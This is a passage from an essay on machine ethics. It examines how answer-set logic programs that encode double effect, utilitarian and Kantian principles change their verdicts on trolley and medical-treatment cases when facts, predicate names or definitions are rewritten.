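Two facts let a collision stop the train: a collision takes the train off the section, and colliding has priority over running. Removing these facts gives surprising results.

| Collision facts kept | Who dies after the push | Verdict on the push |
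|---|---|---|
| effect and priority | the onlooker | impermissible |
| priority only | the onlooker | permissible |
| effect only | the onlooker and the five workmen | permissible |
| neither | the onlooker and the five workmen | permissible |

In the last two rows, the train runs through the onlooker and also kills the workmen. His death prevents nothing, so it is not a means to anything, and no rule forbids the push. The program has no general rule against killing someone for no benefit. Its rule on proportion compares a bad effect with a good one, and here there is no good effect.

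In the second row, the story ends as it did originally, with the onlooker dead, the train stopped and the workmen alive. The train stops even without the effect, because the collision has priority and the train's position lapses after one moment. But the program checks for that effect when it determines what the collision prevented. Without it, the solver finds no link between the onlooker's death and the workmen's survival. The verdict therefore depends on how the programmer recorded the stopping of the train, even when the same people live and die.

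The program also has no counterpart to the predicate `heavy` in the 2007 rules. Any collision stops the train, whether it hits five people or one. This is a fair stipulation for the story, but it is unrealistic, and the verdict on the push depends on it.

#### A side track that rejoins the main one

Now suppose the side track leads back to the workmen. One added line is enough.

```
effect(run(train, side(3)), on(train, main(4))).
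```

If the agent throws the switch, the train still hits the walker on section 3 of the side track and stops. But without the walker, the train would now go on to reach the workmen, so the walker's death prevents theirs. The rule that forbade the push therefore now forbids throwing the switch. If we write `main(5)` instead of `main(4)`, the side track rejoins the main track beyond the workmen, and throwing the switch is permissible again.

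The remedy works best here, where the programmer adds a fact about track layout and the solver works out that a side effect has become a means. This does not settle whether the verdict is right. In 2007 Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote that most people judge diverting the trolley onto a loop impermissible, but their later paper on counterfactuals cites a study in which 56% of respondents thought it permissible.

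A single fact also decides the verdict in Saptawijaya and Pereira's foggy version of the loop case. Fog makes the side track look straight to the agent, so the program treats the track as straight if it contains the fact `foggy`, and as looped otherwise. Diverting the trolley is permissible if the track is treated as straight, but impermissible if it is treated as looped. If the programmer forgot to mention the fog, the program would therefore classify diverting as impermissible.

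#### Group sizes

Berreby and colleagues report that reversing the numbers of people on the two tracks makes switching impermissible because more people will die. The rule they print for this condition can't produce that result. It compares a bad event and a good event that the action causes, but the story has no good events, since no event gives anyone life. The result must come from one of three other rules that the paper mentions but does not print, presumably the one that compares harm caused with harm prevented.

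If that rule has the same form as the printed one, it compares events in pairs and never adds them up. Suppose two people are walking on the side track, so that switching would kill two people and save five. If the workmen are listed as one group of five, the rule compares 2 with 5 and permits switching, but if they are listed as five groups of one, it compares 2 with 1 and forbids it. Whether the agent may save the workmen would therefore depend on how they are grouped. The 2017 framework adds up totals, which should avoid this problem.

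The rule that forbids the push contains no weights, so it would apply regardless of the number of workmen, even if there were five thousand.

#### What pushing does to a person

The first condition of double effect is that the act itself must be good or indifferent. Berreby and colleagues write that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong, but that pushing in itself is not, unlike stealing or lying. The program encodes this judgement by listing only one effect of pushing, a change of place, so pushing violates no right and counts as indifferent.

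The paper gives safety as an example of a right. Suppose we add safety to the rights in the program, along with the fact that pushing someone ends their safety.

```
effect(push(G,B), neg(safe(G))).
```

The push is now undesirable in itself, and the program forbids it whatever the consequences. It would forbid pushing someone onto a track that no train ever uses, and it would forbid the push in the last three rows of the table, where the rule about means did not apply.

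As printed, the rule for this condition concludes `impermissible(A)`, but the constraint that removes forbidden actions uses `impermissible(A,T)`, where T is a time. These are different predicates, so unless someone added the missing T, a solver would report that the push is impermissible and still let the agent perform it.

#### The options on offer

The solver has to choose exactly one of two actions, pushing the onlooker onto section 2 or throwing the switch. Doing nothing isn't an option, although the English version of the story includes it. This omission is hard to notice in the original case, because throwing the switch is permissible. But with the looped track or the reversed group sizes, the program forbids both actions and has no answer set, so it can't give the natural advice to leave the switch alone. Changing the minimum number of actions from one to zero would fix this. The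 2007 program does include watching as an option.

### Names that do not match

A mismatch in names also changes what happens in the published listing. The listing declares that `trainOn(B)` lasts only one moment, but everywhere else it writes the train's position as `on(train,B)`. The declaration therefore doesn't cover the train's position, which would persist by inertia, so the train would remain on every section it had reached. After the push, it would hit the onlooker again at every later moment. The workmen would still be safe, and the push still impermissible.

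A second, more important mismatch is that the listing gives a collision priority over `run(B)`, while the event is called `run(train,B)` elsewhere. Read literally, the listing therefore gives the collision no priority over the running train. The third row of the table shows this case, in which six people die and no rule forbids the push.

The printed facts for the switch also omit one that gives the train's run along the side track precedence over its run along the main track. At moment 0 the agent throws the switch while the train is already running, so at moment 1 the train is on both tracks. The output in the paper's appendix shows the side-track run taking precedence, but without the missing fact the train would continue along both tracks and kill the five workmen and the walker. The program would still permit the switch, because the switch would cause only the walker's death and prevent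 nothing.

These are probably mistakes made in preparing the paper, since the appendix shows the intended results for both actions. But as with the clogged grate, a solver would not report anything wrong with the story.

### Intentions

Berreby and colleagues merge the doctrine's condition on intention with the one about means because they hold that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. If an agent throws the switch because he hates the walker and wants him dead, the 2015 program cannot record this motive and permits the action. In 2018, Berreby and colleagues acknowledged that their model handled intention only implicitly.

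In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) argue that the Paris and Lisbon programs use languages too weak to express intentions and beliefs properly. Their own logic has an operator for what an agent intends at a given time. An action passes only if the system can prove that the agent intends at least one good effect and cannot prove that the agent intends a bad one. This test would reject the hateful agent's action if someone had written down his hatred, or facts from which it follows. Otherwise, the system could not prove the bad intention, and the action would pass that part of the test.

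Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also define a means differently. Their test deletes every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect disappears. For the push, if everything about the onlooker is deleted, the train kills the workmen, so his death counts as a means. But if the programmer describes the harm as "the train has hit the onlooker", the test deletes the train too. The workmen then survive without his death, so his death no longer counts as a means. They call their definition "far from perfect" and say it becomes less intuitive when the two events share objects.

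### How far the world model is free of ethics

Berreby and colleagues replaced the label on each killing with a derivation. Their rules handle both the push and the switch in one program, and work for a new track layout without a new moral rule. The world model is "ethics-free" in the sense that it contains no moral words.

The encoding favours some verdicts over others. The programmer chose the rights, the numbers of people and the actions available to the agent, and also decided that a body stops a train and that a push changes only where someone is. Some of these choices follow the trolley story, which stipulates that the onlooker's body will stop the train. Others, such as what a push does to a person's rights, are moral judgements that the story leaves open.

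## How far do verdicts move when facts or definitions are rewritten?

The 2015 trolley program applied one doctrine to one story. In 2017, Berreby and colleagues applied eight principles to a medical case, then replaced the definition of "good" and applied all eight again. They published both sets of verdicts, so a reader can count the changes and trace each one to the lines that produced it.

In the story, a doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease.

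| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of gamma's 50 cures require an organ transplant, and the organs come from the 30 patients who died. The program records this as a chain of causes. The listing shortens the names of the patient groups.

```
effect(give(alpha), posImpact(15,alpha)).
effect(give(alpha), negImpact(20,alpha)).
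effect(give(alpha), noImpact(65,alpha)).

effect(give(gamma), posImpact(20,gamma)).
effect(give(gamma), negImpact(30,gamma)).
effect(give(gamma), noImpact(20,gamma)).
effect(kill(X,gamma), posImpact(X,gamma)) :- people(X).
```

A positive impact triggers a cure, a negative impact triggers a killing, and `noImpact` triggers an event called `null`, which leaves patients as they were. Gamma cures 20 people directly. According to the last line, killing 30 people makes 30 further cures possible.

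Each principle defines when an action is impermissible, and the program permits everything else. Every weight in this case is 1, so a treatment's score is the number of people for whom its consequences are good minus the number for whom they are bad.

| Principle | An action is impermissible if |
|---|---|
| `pureBad` | it has bad consequences and no good ones |
| `leastBad` | its worst consequence is worse than another action's worst consequence |
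| `benCosts` | its score is below zero |
| `actUti` | another action has a higher score |
| `ruleUti` | the scores of all actions under the same rule add up to less than zero |
| `conduct` | it leads to a killing |
| `kant` | it leads to an event that involves people and is not its aim |
| `dde` | it is bad in itself, has a good effect that results from a bad one, or has a score below zero |

In the first run, the only value is helpfulness. Curing displays it, killing displays its opposite, and leaving someone unchanged displays neither. In the second run, good and bad depend on the right to life instead. Here "yes" means permissible.

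| Principle | Helpfulness: alpha | beta | gamma | Right to life: alpha | beta | gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pureBad` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `leastBad` | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| `benCosts` | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `actUti` | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| `ruleUti` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `conduct` | no | no | no | no | no | no |
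| `kant` | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| `dde` | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

The new definition changes 4 of the 24 verdicts. Alpha becomes permissible under `benCosts`, `actUti` and `dde`, and gamma becomes impermissible under `actUti`. Six of the other verdicts could not have changed, because `conduct` and `kant` don't refer to good or bad.

The printed rule for double effect refers to `benefitsCosts`, but the principle is named `benCosts` in the program. Taken literally, the rule would permit alpha in both runs, and only three verdicts would differ. The published verdicts fit the rule if it is read as referring to `benCosts`.

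A verdict in this program can change because someone holds a different value or describes the causes differently, or because a definition doesn't match the concept it is named after. The verdicts on the variants below were derived by hand from the printed rules, without a solver, except where Berreby and colleagues report the result.

### Counting the unchanged patients

The two runs use different rules for what makes an event good.

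```
% values
good(E,X,M) :- effect(E,involves(X)), effect(E,displays(M)), value(M).

% rights
good(E,X,M) :- effect(E,involves(X)), not effect(E,neg(M)), right(M).
```

The rule for values requires an event to display the value, but the rule for rights requires only that the program lists no violation. The `null` event therefore counts as good under the rights rule, and each unchanged patient adds a point.

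| Treatment | Score for helpfulness | Score for the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

This explains all four changes. Alpha's score is no longer negative, so `benCosts` and `dde` now permit it. Alpha also scores highest of the three, so `actUti` permits it instead of gamma, which has gone from the highest score to the lowest.

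Each score in the last column equals 100 minus twice the number of deaths, so cures don't affect it. A sugar pill that changed nothing would score 100, the same as a drug that cured everyone.

Someone with a strict enough view of killing might also rank alpha first, which would be a real disagreement about values. But it would be odd to defend the right to life by saying that leaving a patient ill is as good as curing them. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia dropped this definition in their 2018 French revision, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*. They write that an event has to restore what a right protects to count as good, and that not violating the right isn't enough.

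If we put the revised definition into the 2017 case, the cured and the unchanged both count as zero, because no event brings anyone back to life. The scores are then −20, −25 and −30. The ranking stays the same, but every treatment now has only bad consequences, so `pureBad`, `benCosts`, `ruleUti` and `dde` forbid all three. As a result, 11 of the 24 verdicts differ from the published ones for the right to life. Redefining the right changes almost three times as many verdicts as substituting it for helpfulness did.

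The revision also mentions a right to health, which a cure restores. If we add it with the same weight as the right to life, the scores return to −5, 5 and 20, and all 24 verdicts match those for helpfulness. So the difference between the two published runs comes from counting unchanged patients as a success, not from using rights instead of values.

### How many cures make up for a death?

Under the helpfulness scores, one cure makes up for one death. This is a disputed value judgment that no fact about the drugs could settle. In the revision, a programmer can give bad effects more weight than good ones, but Berreby and colleagues set both weights to 1 in the medical case.

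If a death counts as much as w cures, a treatment's score is its cures minus w times its deaths. Beta's score falls below zero when w exceeds 1.2, and gamma's when w exceeds about 1.67. At w = 2, alpha, beta and gamma score −25, −20 and −10, so `benCosts`, `ruleUti` and `dde` forbid all three. Act utilitarianism still permits gamma, because treating nobody, which would score 0, isn't among the doctor's options. It switches to alpha only when w exceeds 3.5.

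Berreby and colleagues themselves try adding a second value, respect for the dead. A transplant violates it, so gamma's score drops by 30 to −10. The revision has ten principles and gives 30 verdicts, five of which change. Two of the five concern beta, although beta involves no transplants. Act utilitarianism now permits beta because beta has the highest remaining score. Rule utilitarianism now forbids it because beta and gamma fall under the same rule and their combined score is −5.

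The printed listing declares this value as `respectTDead`, with an extra T. Taken literally, this spelling would keep the new value from changing any of the 30 verdicts.

### Do the deaths cause the cures?

In total, gamma cured 50 patients, killed 30 and left 20 unchanged. If the programmer enters those totals as direct effects of the treatment, as the program does for alpha and beta, the numbers of patients who live and die don't change, and gamma still scores 20 for helpfulness. But the killings no longer lead to any cures, so the doctrine of double effect now permits gamma. The other 23 verdicts stay the same.

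The opposite change is just as easy. If one of beta's 30 cures had depended on an organ from a patient whom beta killed, the programmer would have to link that cure to the deaths, and `dde` would forbid beta. The rule has no threshold, so one such cure would have the same effect as 30.

A doctor can look up the source of a cure, unlike the value of a death. The version with 50 direct cures is false for the story as told, but a programmer who had seen only the totals would have no reason to suspect this.

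Deciding where the doctor's action ends is harder. The revision makes the transplant an automatic event, and Berreby and colleagues note that this includes the decision to operate in the decision to give gamma. If a programmer made the transplant a separate action instead, giving gamma would cure 20 people and kill 30, and double effect would forbid it because the harm outweighs the good. The transplant would cure people and kill nobody, so double effect would permit it if helpfulness were the only value. Double effect forbids giving gamma in both versions, but it forbids using the organs only when the transplant is treated as part of giving gamma.

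The size of an event also affects the verdict. In the 2017 version, each treatment caused a single event that killed 20, 25 or 30 people, so `leastBad` permitted only alpha. The revision divides the patients into 20 groups of five. The worst single consequence of every treatment is now five deaths, so the same principle permits all three. Berreby and colleagues point out that this result depends on how the modeller divides up the effects. They add a version of the principle that totals the harm, which again permits only alpha.

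### Which rule does a treatment fall under?

In the 2017 program, all three treatments fall under the rule `uncertainCures`. Their helpfulness scores total 20, so rule utilitarianism permits all of them, even alpha, which kills more people than it cures. If the programmer gives alpha its own rule, that rule's total is −5 and rule utilitarianism forbids alpha. With the right to life as originally defined, alpha scores 60, so giving it a separate rule doesn't change the verdict.

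Berreby and colleagues made a similar change in their revision. Alpha falls under a rule for drugs not tested on animals, so their table shows it as impermissible. Beta and gamma fall under a rule for drugs with clinical tests and are permissible. If we add the fact that someone has tested alpha on animals, it becomes permissible too, even though its effects on the patients are the same.

Choosing the rule that an action falls under is an old philosophical problem, but the program's definition of rule utilitarianism also fails to match the concept. As Berreby and colleagues explain, rule utilitarianism judges a rule by what would happen if all or most people followed it. The program instead adds up the scores of the treatments listed under the rule, as if the doctor gave each one to a different group of a hundred patients. The story contains no such plan, and a general practice of giving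 uncertain cures need not use each drug equally often. Choosing a better rule for alpha would not fix this mismatch.

### Kant's formula as a list of aims

The rule named `kant` is a clearer case. It encodes Kant's Formula of the End in Itself, which forbids treating people merely as means and requires always treating them as ends as well. The version given here omits the rule's references to time and simulation.

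```
imp(kant,A) :- act(A), cons(A,E), effect(E,involves(X)), not aim(A,E).
```

Here `cons(A,E)` means that event E is a consequence of action A. The programmer lists each action's aims, and the only aim of all three treatments is to cure. The killings involve people and are not aims, so the rule forbids every treatment. That seems like a verdict a strict Kantian might give.

But the rule would give the same verdict if nobody died. Suppose a new drug cures 99 patients, harms nobody and leaves one patient unchanged. The `null` event involves that patient and is not an aim, so the rule forbids the drug.

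The 2017 rule would also forbid a much better plan for the doctor's patients. In the revised story, the disease has six variants, which determine whom each drug cures or kills, and no test can tell them apart. If there were a test, the doctor could choose the right drug for each patient, curing 65 of them and killing nobody. The rule would forbid this because 35 patients would stay ill.

The rule can also permit a killing. Suppose we add a poison to the treatments, with these two facts.

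```
effect(give(poison), negImpact(100,poison)).
aim(give(poison), kill(100,poison)).
```

Without the second fact, the rule forbids giving the poison. Adding that fact makes the killing an aim, and since no other event involves anyone, the poisoner's intention to kill makes the poisoning permissible under the rule.

Kant's formula concerns whether a person is an end, but the program checks whether an event is an aim. An event can be an aim without the person it affects being an end, as when a murderer aims at an event that destroys a person.

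In the revision, an event involves a person only if it is bad for that person. Berreby and colleagues call this definition a first approximation. It makes the drug with one unchanged patient permissible, but the poisoning remains permissible too. They still class the Kantian rule as purely deontological, meaning that it doesn't depend on consequences, although it now depends on the definition of "bad". If respect for the dead were the only value, killing a patient wouldn't be bad, and the rule would permit alpha and beta. It would even permit gamma, where the transplants would be bad for the dead donors but would count as aims because they cure the recipients.

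#### Comparing people instead of events

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) define an action as treating someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. The action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. The poisoner's goal is bad for the poisoned patients, so they are not treated as ends, and declaring the killing as the goal no longer makes it permissible.

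The modeller can choose between two readings of "means". On the narrower reading, a person is a means if something that happens to them because of the action helps to bring about a goal. On the broader reading, anyone affected by a consequence that depends on the action is a means.

We can apply both readings to the doctor's case, taking the cures as goals and recording only outcomes as affecting patients. The narrower reading forbids gamma but permits alpha and beta, because the deaths they cause contribute to no cure. The broader reading forbids all three. Both readings permit the drug that leaves one patient unchanged, because it doesn't affect that patient.

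This seems much closer to Kant, but the verdicts still depend on single facts. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Lindner and Bentzen report that the action is impermissible but becomes permissible once the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals.

In another example, Bob wants to kill himself to escape pain, and his death is the goal. The action is impermissible because the model doesn't list his death as affecting him positively. Lindner and Bentzen leave this fact out because Bob would no longer exist to benefit. Someone who thinks an end to suffering can benefit the sufferer would add that one fact, and the same definition would then permit the suicide.

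### Is changing the verdicts the point?

Berreby and colleagues can reply that they built the framework for such changes. A user can replace one module, keep the others fixed and see what happens, as they do in their second table. They also describe their encoding of the deontological principles as "just one of many possible translations". Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) continued this modular approach in ACE (Action-Causality-Ethics), which they call the logical continuation of the earlier work.

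For disputed values, I think this reply would satisfy most critics.

People who disagree about how many cures make up for a death can each enter their own number and see which verdicts depend on it, whereas a program with one fixed number would hide their disagreement.

The reply is less convincing for definitions. Because the rules are short and public, anyone can find a faulty one and replace it, as Berreby and colleagues did with their rule for rights. But a principle can have many translations, and not all of them are acceptable. A rule that permits a poisoning because the poisoner means to kill is not a version of Kant's formula, and someone who sees only the label `kant` in a table of verdicts can't tell.

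Facts about the world belong to the part of the framework that Berreby and colleagues call ethics-free, which a user comparing moral theories would keep fixed. But a harmless correction to these facts can also change the moral verdicts. In the revision, a killing ends a patient's life but not the patient's illness, so the printed output lists dead patients as still sick. A careful programmer might add a rule that the killing ends the illness too.

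```
effect(kills(X,G,Z), neg(sick(X))) :- auto(kills(X,G,Z)).
```

But the revision counts any event that ends an illness as helpful and as one of the doctor's aims. Killing a patient ends the illness, so it would count as helpful as well as harmful, and alpha's score would rise from −5 to 15. With helpfulness as the only value, 6 of the 30 verdicts would change from impermissible to permissible. Alpha would pass the tests of costs and benefits, rule utilitarianism and double effect, and the Kantian rule would permit all three treatments.

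## Is the choice of predicates already a moral judgement?

In the doctor's case, the way a programmer described a death changed what the program permitted. Anscombe (1958) raised a general form of this problem against Kant in *Modern Moral Philosophy*. She called his rule about maxims useless unless someone stipulates which descriptions of an action are relevant. She thought his views on lying were so rigid that he never considered other relevant descriptions of a lie, such as one that included the circumstances.

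Ganascia's program has the same gap. It gives the narrator two possible maxims, `truth` and `lie`, and makes anyone with `lie` untrustworthy. We could describe the second maxim more specifically without changing any other line.

```
maxim(i,lie_to_murderer) or -maxim(i,lie_to_murderer).
```

If the narrator adopts the maxim `lie_to_murderer`, everyone else still gets it too. But the rule about trust applies only to `lie`, and no rule in the program says that a lie to a murderer is a lie. Everyone therefore stays trustworthy, and the solver returns two answer sets, one for the truth and one for the lie. If we added `untrust(P) :- maxim(P,lie_to_murderer)`, the program would forbid the lie again. Kant and his critics disagree, roughly speaking, about whether to add that line.

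Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, retells another of Anscombe's examples, in which a man poisons a group of Nazis through their water supply. He can be described as moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants. All four descriptions are true, but Kant's test doesn't give the same result for all of them, since everyone can move an arm without contradiction.

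A program that judges actions by their effects doesn't have to choose between these descriptions. It can list the moving arm, the full tank and the poisoned inhabitants as effects of one action. Renaming `open_sluice` to `a1` throughout the sluice program doesn't change the verdict. But the programmer must still decide which effects to list, and a list that stopped at the full tank would make the action look harmless. Anscombe thought that Mill's utilitarianism had a similar problem, because almost any action can be described so that it falls under several principles of utility. We saw this when the verdict on alpha changed with the rule it fell under.

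### Narrowing a maxim until it passes

If people are free to choose the description, they can pick one that gives the verdict they want. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone adopted this maxim, only people called John Doe would lie. They are too few to damage trust, so their lies would still work and the maxim would pass. Yet John Doe is making an exception for himself, which the test is supposed to prevent.

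One reply is that a person's name is morally irrelevant. Singh points out that this reply needs a definition of relevance, which she doesn't have. She lists the difficulty of choosing relevant circumstances as a limitation of her system.

Her definitions can't quite express the John Doe maxim anyway. In her logic, an act has a slot for the person who does it, but the circumstances have no such slot. "My name is John Doe" is therefore true or false of a whole world, and in a world where it is true, universalizing the maxim makes everyone lie, whatever their own name is. The name no longer exempts anybody. But ordinary circumstances work the same way, so when "I am short of money" holds, the universal law has rich people making false promises too. A user could bring the exemption back by moving the name into the act, as "lies if called John Doe". Only the John Does would then lie. (This leaves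 aside the flaw in her definition of a well-formed maxim.)

Rewording a maxim is sometimes legitimate. Singh mentions critics who worry that Kant's test forbids a man to marry another man. The maxim "when I am a man, I will marry a man" seems to fail, since there would be no more children if all men followed it. Kantians often reply that the correct circumstance is "when I love a man", and that version passes. Singh accepts the correction because people generally marry for love. I think she is right, but someone who believes that marriage exists for the sake of children would reject the new wording, and the test can't settle which description of the circumstances is correct.

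Singh also describes a drone that must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory, when shrapnel would probably harm civilians in the hospital next door. She suggests the maxim of bombing a factory next to a hospital, when at war, in order to end the war soon. This maxim includes the hospital but not the probable injuries. Another programmer might include the injuries or leave out the hospital. She leaves translating situations into maxims for future work, which might use machine learning or rules of thumb for "moral closeness".

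### The principle the agent really acts on

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has a more principled answer. On her account, a maxim is the agent's own underlying principle, so an agent can't pick any true description that happens to pass. If John Doe would still lie for money if he had a different name, his name isn't part of his maxim. The man at the pump can't claim that his maxim is to move his arm, because he moves it to poison people. O'Neill returned to Anscombe's objection in *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2010).

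This works well against artificial descriptions but helps less when several descriptions are honest. Vaccarino Bremner quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who notes that one can describe a person's real intentions accurately in more or less detail, mentioning some features and omitting others.

For a programmer, O'Neill's account makes the maxim a fact about psychology. In a story about a person, someone has to write that fact down, and the evidence for it may be thin. The maxims behind the machine's own choices look easier to identify, because we can inspect the rules that produced those choices. If the program lies whenever it needs money, needing money is the circumstance in its maxim, and nobody can narrow the maxim afterwards by adding a convenient name. This is a useful safeguard against later tailoring, but a programmer who wanted the exemption could put the name into the rule from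 the start, and the machine would then really be following the tailored maxim.

### Rules of moral salience

Barbara Herman, another Kantian, accepts that the test can't work alone. She proposes "rules of moral salience", which pick out the morally significant features of a situation before anyone tests a maxim. Vaccarino Bremner explains that people learn these rules through upbringing and moral training, so the rules depend on culture. She adds that Herman does not count them as moral rules. Someone who had learned them would notice that John Doe is deceiving a person for money and would ignore his name.

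In a logic program, salience rules would derive morally loaded predicates from plainer ones. The medical program already has a simple version, in which curing someone displays helpfulness. Vaccarino Bremner gives a harder case, observing that if we judge a scene to be "bullying" rather than "teasing", we have already half decided to intervene. A programmer who enters `bullying(sam,lee)` as a scenario fact has therefore made much of the moral judgement by hand, whereas with a salience rule the program would derive that fact.

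```
mocks(sam,lee).   distressed(lee).   friends(sam,lee).
bullying(X,Y) :- mocks(X,Y), distressed(Y), not friends(X,Y).
```

Here the solver can't derive that Sam is bullying Lee, because they are friends. Many people would say that friends can bully each other. If they delete the last condition, the solver will derive the bullying.

Someone still had to notice that Lee was distressed. *A Kantian Approach to Education for Moral Sensitivity* (Formosa, 2021) treats this noticing as part of moral expertise, along with organizing and interpreting what one has noticed. O'Neill agrees that noticing bullying is ethically important, but she classes it as theoretical judgement and thinks practical judgement begins when we decide whether to step in. Her division resembles the one between an "ethics-free" world model and the ethical rules applied to it. Vaccarino Bremner's point about teasing is an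 objection to both divisions.

Herman's own lectures suggest that a list of salience rules would fall short. In *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) compares moral competence to being able to read. Moral competence is learned, and people can use it only "in a local idiom". Having the facts is not enough, just as a person who can name and date the great operas of the nineteenth century but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. Herman also stresses that people inherit faults from their parents and values from unjust institutions. A programmer who wrote down what they had learned to notice would also be writing down those faults and values.

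Some philosophers, known as particularists, doubt that any set of rules could be adequate, because a new feature can always reverse the verdict. In Jonathan Dancy's example, causing pain is wrong. Causing it as a legal punishment is not wrong, but if the person was unjustly convicted, it is wrong after all. This pattern is easy to write with negation as failure.

```
wrong(A)   :- causes_pain(A), not excused(A).
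excused(A) :- legal_punishment(A), not unjust_conviction(A).
```

The program gives Dancy's verdict in all three cases, so reversals alone are no objection to logic programming. But the solver can't add new exceptions itself, so if nobody records that the conviction was unjust, the program classifies the punishment as excused.

Drawing on her reading of Kant, Vaccarino Bremner thinks that moral judgement includes the ability to form a new concept when a case fits none of the existing ones, and to revise one's principles to include it. An answer set solver can only apply the predicates it was given, so a person has to do the revising.

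### What the trolley story leaves out

The legal scholar John Mikhail has argued that ordinary people also have to supply a description before they can judge a trolley case. The story describes where people are standing and what the switch does, but usually not whether a death is a means or a side effect, or what the agent intends. On Mikhail's account, people unconsciously fill this in by putting the events in order, working out what causes what, classifying the effects as good or bad, and inferring which effects the agent intends. Their verdict depends more on this structural description than on the wording of the story.

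A programmer has to translate the English story explicitly, which a listener does without noticing. The programmer writes the tracks, the collisions and the people's positions as domain axioms and scenario facts. Whether the solver derives that a death is a means or the programmer writes it in, someone has to translate the story before anyone can apply the doctrine of double effect to it.

Part of Mikhail's account poses a problem for anyone who wants to describe an act before judging it morally. Throwing the switch saves five people and kills one, and the agent's hand movement doesn't show which effect the agent wanted. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) ran one study with adults and one with preschoolers, and their results suggest that when an unfamiliar action has more than one salient effect, people assume the agent intended the good one. They call this a "good intention prior", and Mikhail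 had earlier called it a presumption of innocence.

So people seem to use a judgement about what is good to infer a fact about someone's mind. A programmer who reads the trolley story and writes that the agent aims to save the five has probably done the same. The fact contains no moral word, but the programmer would have had little reason to choose that aim over the other without some view about which effect is good.

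One could write the presumption as a default rule that an agent intends the good effects of an action unless the program contains evidence of another motive. This would help with Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test, which requires proof that the agent intends at least one good effect. But it would also attribute a good intention to the man who throws the switch out of hatred, unless someone had recorded his hatred in the program.

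People may also supply features other than intention. Greene, Stewart and colleagues studied "personal force", which is present when the agent's own muscles directly produce the force on the victim, as in a push. They found that personal force affected people's judgements, but only when the harm was a means. If the agent instead pulled a lever that dropped the onlooker on the bridge through a trapdoor, the 2015 trolley program would record the same effect as for the push, a change of place onto section 2 of the main track, so it would have to give the same verdict.

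Leaving out muscular force is probably a mistake if the program is supposed to predict people's moral judgements, because muscular force influences them. If the program is supposed to determine what is right, many philosophers would defend leaving it out as morally irrelevant. That defence is a moral argument, and the programmer relied on it, perhaps without noticing, by giving pushing only one effect.

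### What the names contribute

The English names in a program can hide how little it contains. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) criticized "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what they still need to show. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented part of understanding. As *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts, Melanie Mitchell later included the use of such names in a list of fallacies about AI.

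He suggested the same test for facts. "Happiness is a state of mind" looks like knowledge when a program stores it in English words, but much less so once STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073. The essay *Truly Part of You* adds that nobody can recover the suggestive names from what is left after they are deleted. We can try the test on the medical program's rule for Kant's Formula of the End in Itself.

```
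g1(g2,A) :- g3(A), g4(A,E), g5(E,g6(X)), not g7(A,E).
```

If we make the same replacements in the rest of the program, the solver returns the same verdicts. Under the rule, an action gets a certain mark if it leads to an event that has a certain kind of effect and is missing from a certain list. Hardly anyone would recognize Kant in this. It is also less surprising that such a rule permitted a poisoning.

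The rules give some predicates more meaning than others. If we renamed `holds` in the event calculus, a reader could still work out from the rules that it stands for something that events start and stop and that otherwise persists. The sluice program uses `good` only to make an action impermissible if it causes the loss of whatever has that label, so `do_not_end` would be a more accurate name. Without rules connecting it to what agents believe, what they plan and what they do when a plan fails, a predicate called `intends` would be only a list of people paired with events.

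The same goes for `impermissible`. In a logic program, the force of a prohibition comes from the constraint that removes forbidden actions. The trolley program's misprinted rule would give the verdict "impermissible" without preventing any action. Anscombe complained that "ought" in its special moral sense had become "a word retaining the suggestion of force" without a real concept behind it. She was writing about the loss of belief in a divine lawgiver, but her description also fits this verdict.

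McDermott's test can't show that a rule is wrong. It removes the reader's sense that the rule must be right because its name is.

### Can a description of the world be neutral?

There is a good case that predicates can be chosen without making a moral judgement. People who disagree about pushing the onlooker can agree on which section of track the train has reached, and whether the grate at the end of the ditch is clogged doesn't depend on anyone's views about neighbours. People don't have to agree on which features are relevant either, because a modeller can include every feature that any of them cares about and let each ethical rule use the ones it needs. Someone who thinks muscular force matters could add it to the trolley program, and the rule about means would not use it.

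Anscombe's discussion of facts offers some further support. If I order potatoes and the grocer delivers them and sends me a bill, I normally owe the grocer money. If I then dodge the debt, I am a "bilker", and she thought one could use even that word in a merely factual way. So a predicate can sound moral and still follow from plain facts. She added that the facts don't guarantee the conclusion, because exceptional circumstances can always make a difference and no theory can provide for all of them in advance.

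The objection is that a modeller can include only the features that someone has thought of. The sluice program contains no fact about who owns the water, so if a user replaced its ethical rule with one against theft, the program would lack the facts needed to apply it.

```
impermissible(A) :- act(A), takes(A,X), owner(X,P), not consents(P,A).
```

The world model has no predicates for taking or owning, so the new rule can't forbid anything. The program permits opening the sluice even if all the water belongs to a village downstream. Although the facts in the world model were all true and none was a moral claim, the choice of which facts to include had already prevented the program from considering theft.

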